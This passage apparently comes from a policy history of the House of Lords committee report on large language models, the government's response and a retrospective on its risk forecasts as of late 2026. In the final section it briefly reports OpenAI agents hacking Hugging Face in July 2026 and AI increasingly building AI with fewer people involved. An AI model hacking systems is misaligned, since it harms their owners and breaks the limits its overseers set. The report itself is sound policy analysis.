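The committee discusses influence in its third chapter, which is mainly about competition between companies that keep their models closed and those that release them openly. The peers thought regulatory capture or groupthink might produce rules that favoured a few companies, for instance by keeping out new competitors. Capture could happen through lobbying, or because officials without technical knowledge relied on a small pool of private-sector experts. A footnote describes groupthink as a dominant intellectual viewpoint that escapes systematic challenge, and cites a parliamentary report on the lessons of the Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war.

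The peers' warning about groupthink is close to The Citizens' complaint about the taskforce, since honest advisers can still fail to question one another. But the peers did not examine whether the taskforce suffered from groupthink.

Effective altruism is not part of the committee's argument. In the third chapter, the phrase appears only in the web address of Politico Europe's article, which the committee cited once for critics' view that catastrophic risk was distracting people from copyright, bias and reliability, and once to illustrate public interest in Hogarth. Elsewhere the committee cited a post on the Effective Altruism Forum as a source on destructive cyber tools. The peers were worried about private-sector influence. They noted concern that people focused on catastrophe, often the same people who had developed the models, were dominating the safety debate. The committee therefore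 knew of the main press account of the movement's influence, but neither adopted nor investigated it.

In examining conflicts of interest, the committee focused on Hogarth, who had invested, both personally and through his investment platform, in businesses in the field he was to oversee. Stowell exchanged letters with Sarah Munby, DSIT's most senior official, and the peers questioned Hogarth in public and Munby in private. They found no suggestion of a link between his investments, his appointment and the later change in policy, and they praised him for accepting a financial loss. But they criticised DSIT for setting no deadline for confirming publicly that he had completed the agreed safeguards, and for publishing too little about what those safeguards were. The committee disclosed more about its own specialist adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, whose interests and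 safeguards it listed in an appendix.

### Criticism from advocates of growth

Much of the pressure on the committee came from people who thought the government was neglecting business. Mind Foundry, a software firm, feared that "ill-conceived and strict regulation" would hold back opportunities. The Royal Academy of Engineering warned that Britain would lose influence over international standards unless it quickly became a centre for developing and using language models. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai argued that safety work needed people who had built commercial models. The committee agreed with him and concluded that Britain could not lead on AI safety for long without strong companies and universities to train and keep experts.

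They asked for more computing power, better support for companies that grow out of university research, and a study of whether the state should acquire its own language model. They feared that Britain would otherwise fall behind its competitors and depend on a few foreign companies.

Unions and rights groups had also called the government's focus narrow, but they were concerned about people AI was already harming. The committee found no plausible evidence of imminent mass unemployment and recommended retraining for workers who lost out. That recommendation fell well short of the say in decisions that the TUC and its allies had requested.

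The peers did take discrimination seriously. They cited the Post Office Horizon scandal as a warning against trusting faulty technology. They also found that the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the regulator responsible for discrimination, had no specialists in AI governance, no data scientists and too little money to pursue legal remedies. These gaps are among the best evidence in the dispute that the state was poorly prepared for present harms, but they do not show that concern about extinction was the cause, since the staffing problems could easily have been older.

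Some of those who warned of capture had their own interests. Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm that invests in start-ups and would benefit from lighter rules, told the peers that large AI companies must not use "speculative claims of AI risk" to build a "government-protected cartel". Ben Brooks of Stability AI asked the government to make competition in AI "an explicit policy objective". The committee recommended this in nearly the same words in a report that also warned about corporate influence, though the recommendation may well be right.

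### Where the peers disagreed with the critics

The committee called wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and said they must not distract policymakers. It judged such risks almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within ten. It had little evidence for the ten-year forecast. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from language models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought they were only a piece of the puzzle but could not say with certainty that the missing pieces would take more than 20 years. The committee also noted surveys in which industry respondents gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2035.

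The committee treated catastrophic risk separately. It used a scale from the National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies, and defined a catastrophe as an event that caused more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. It discussed a biological or chemical attack, advanced cyber weapons and the failure of critical infrastructure. It considered none of these likely within three years but would not rule them out. McLean had told the committee that there were no agreed warning signs for such a catastrophe, and the committee called this gap an "intelligence blind spot".

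They therefore wanted the government to have more power over dangerous models. They wrote that relying on voluntary commitments from a few companies would be "naïve" because the leaders who made them could be replaced overnight, as OpenAI's recent boardroom crisis had shown. They asked for compulsory safety tests and for powers to suspend a model's release or order its recall. Many safety researchers could have supported these proposals, though not critics who thought catastrophic risk was a fantasy.

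### The minister's first reaction

DSIT first told the media that it did "not accept" the findings. Four days later Donelan appeared before the peers. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024) records that she rejected the idea that the government had put safety ahead of innovation, calling them "two sides of the same coin". She argued that the government had to deal with the risks because a frightened public would not use the technology. She partly blamed the press for chasing clicks with stories of catastrophe.

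Baroness Harding, a Conservative member, asked Donelan what she was doing to prevent regulatory capture. Donelan replied that the department had taken on a secondee from civil society to help with the white paper, and that the summit's guests had included companies with only three employees. She said about a third of the guests came from civil society, a third from companies and a third from countries. That roughly matches the published list if universities count as civil society. Listening to more people makes capture less likely, but the peers were also asking who inside the department would challenge a policy once officials had settled on it.

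Harding then asked which risks the institute should act on first. Donelan called this "the wrong positioning" because the next models might bring new dangers within months. She said bias, discrimination and threats to elections were already at the front of ministers' minds. When Harding asked whether the agencies countering such harms had received bigger budgets, Donelan mentioned £10 million to improve regulators' skills, an answer that Harding said "sounded like no".

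### The written response

The UK Government's *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (2024) appeared on 2 May, with a letter that Donelan (2024) had signed on 17 April. Ministers answered the recommendations in groups and did not mark each one as accepted or rejected, so the last column below is a judgement based on what they promised.

| What the committee recommended | How the government replied | Result |
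|---|---|---|
| DSIT and regulators should adopt "enhanced governance measures" against inadvertent capture and groupthink, covering policy work, dealings with industry and outside advice | The institute's research staff already declared their interests | Declined in effect |
| For high-profile AI roles, publish the types of safeguard and confirm within six months of appointment that they are complete | DSIT had a conflicts process; no promise to publish | Declined in effect |
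| Make market competition an explicit policy objective | A competition bill would give the regulator new powers | Partly accepted |
| Rebalance rhetoric, attention and funding towards opportunity | The approach was already balanced, with over £3.5 billion invested since 2014 | Declined as unnecessary |
| Appoint a "balanced cadre of advisers" to the institute, including ethicists and social scientists | The institute would recruit "sociotechnical experts" and already worked with ethicists; nothing on advisers | Partly accepted |
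| The institute should publish an assessment of routes to catastrophe and warning signs at once, then plan mitigations and encourage systems that are safe by design | It was testing models and supporting an international scientific report | Partly accepted |
| The institute should find ways to track released models, standardise documentation and review when openly publishing models is safe | Any policy on open models would be "nuanced" and "targeted"; nothing on tracking | Mostly unanswered |
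| The institute should develop robust ways to identify and reduce risks to society | Its first tests would cover societal harms | Accepted |
| Publish an AI risk register that includes societal risks and draws on civil society | DSIT was building one that covered bias and catastrophe; no promise to publish | Partly accepted |
| DSIT should encourage ethical development, for example through government purchasing and accredited standards | Support for technical standards; nothing on purchasing | Partly accepted |
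| Develop compulsory tests for high-risk, high-impact models, with powers to suspend or recall them | Some binding measures would eventually be necessary, but ministers would not "rush to regulate" | Agreed in principle, deferred |
| DSIT should staff the central teams that support regulators and report on progress | It was building them in stages and would give an update that spring | Accepted |
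| Give the main regulators standard powers to investigate AI, and meaningful sanctions | DSIT would review gaps in their powers | Deferred |
| Ask the Law Commission to review who is liable for harm | DSIT was consulting legal experts itself | Partly accepted |
| Explore a language model for the state's own use | Unsuitable at this stage and perhaps not feasible | Declined |
| Say whether copyright law gives creators enough protection | The law was complex and disputed | Declined |

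The committee and the government also agreed that a law covering only language models would be premature. The government conceded most on future rules for companies and least on checks on its own decisions. When the committee asked how DSIT would notice if its advisers all made the same mistake, DSIT answered only that the advisers declared their financial interests.

### Stowell's rejoinder

Stowell (2024) replied on the day the response came out. She saw more common ground than DSIT's first comment had suggested, and welcomed the department's work on start-ups, computing power and safety tests. She placed the shift towards high-stakes safety between April 2023 and January 2024, and observed that many of the initiatives ministers now cited were planned before that shift. This weakens the government's claim to balance, because earlier plans cannot show what ministers prioritised later.

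She was "disappointed" that the government had not publicly committed to stronger safeguards against capture, and said these had to go beyond declaring interests. She warned that even an unfounded impression that policymakers were close to technology leaders could do lasting damage to public trust. She called the government's record on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating", and pointed out that the institute had about £400 million and the prime minister's attention, while copyright had got a series of failed round tables.

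In her answer of 16 May, Donelan (2024) argued that the government had reduced its dependence on outsiders by hiring technical experts, "without compromising our impartiality". She repeated that the institute was not a regulator and said it would not determine regulation. She also wrote that its researchers and engineers had experience from leading AI companies. Hiring them therefore could not by itself bring in a different outlook. Sunak called a general election six days later.

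### The Commons science committee

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which questioned Clifford and Mian after the summit, also conducted its own inquiry into AI governance. Its interim report of August 2023 set out twelve challenges, starting with bias and ending with the possibility that AI might threaten human life. The MPs wanted these challenges to form the basis of the discussions at Bletchley. Their list covered both present harms and extinction, but ministers later chose a narrower agenda.

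In their final report in May 2024, the MPs were more concerned about enforcement. They called the £10 million for regulators insufficient and wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if voluntary commitments failed. They also urged it to name any developer that had refused to let the institute test a model before release. The Lords went further on compulsion and wanted ministers to start developing mandatory tests immediately.

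### The Lords debate under Labour

The peers debated their report on 21 November 2024, after Labour had taken office. Stowell had shifted her emphasis further towards growth. According to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), she still wanted better warning signs for catastrophe, but said Britain could not "let fear dominate the conversation" and that the greatest danger was missing the technology's opportunities. She criticised Labour for cancelling a supercomputer in Edinburgh and asked for an assurance that compulsory tests would apply only to the largest and riskiest models.

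She also reported progress on one recommendation the previous government had not taken up. DSIT had now published the conflicts of interest of key senior figures, which she said set "a really good example". She repeated her warning about capture and said ministers should deter bad behaviour by big technology companies, "not defer to it".

Lord Knight, a Labour peer who had joined the committee after it finished the report, agreed that Sunak's government had taken too narrow a view of safety. But he said that AI could pose an extinction risk to humanity, and asked for guard-rails like those in medicine and defence. He also said that most members of the Lords left technology to "a small group of usual suspects", and that the House needed more diverse opinions.

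According to Hansard, Baroness Healy, a Labour member of the committee, welcomed the new government's belief that AI could start an era of economic growth. In the following months, Labour put more emphasis on AI's opportunities but gave less weight to the committee's requests about society. The peers had wanted ethicists at the institute and better ways to detect discrimination, but ministers removed bias from the institute's remit.

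### The three-year forecast in late 2026

The committee's three-year forecast period ends in February 2027. Its central forecast has held so far, since Britain has had no AI disaster on the scale the committee called catastrophic. The committee also expected criminals and hostile states to use AI mainly to make existing attacks easier. Its "reasonable worst case" for cyber-attacks involved critical public services, and the recent attack on the DWP fits that description if the attackers did use AI.

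The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee was also right to expect that developers might use AI to build AI. It thought this could significantly speed up parts of the work and leave fewer people involved. The institute's directors told Burnham in November 2026 that this was already happening.

Its hope that concern about existential risk would decline as understanding grew has not come true, as the same letter from the directors shows. The ten-year forecast runs to 2034 and could still prove correct, but one reason for confidence in it has weakened. Russell had told the peers that language models could not make and carry out long-term plans, but the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could evidently manage plans of some length.

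The missing warning signs matter more now than in 2024, and Britain still has no compulsory tests. The peers had expected trouble getting access to models from countries such as China, and thought Britain could draw on goodwill in the United States. But the White House interrupted the institute's access in September 2026.
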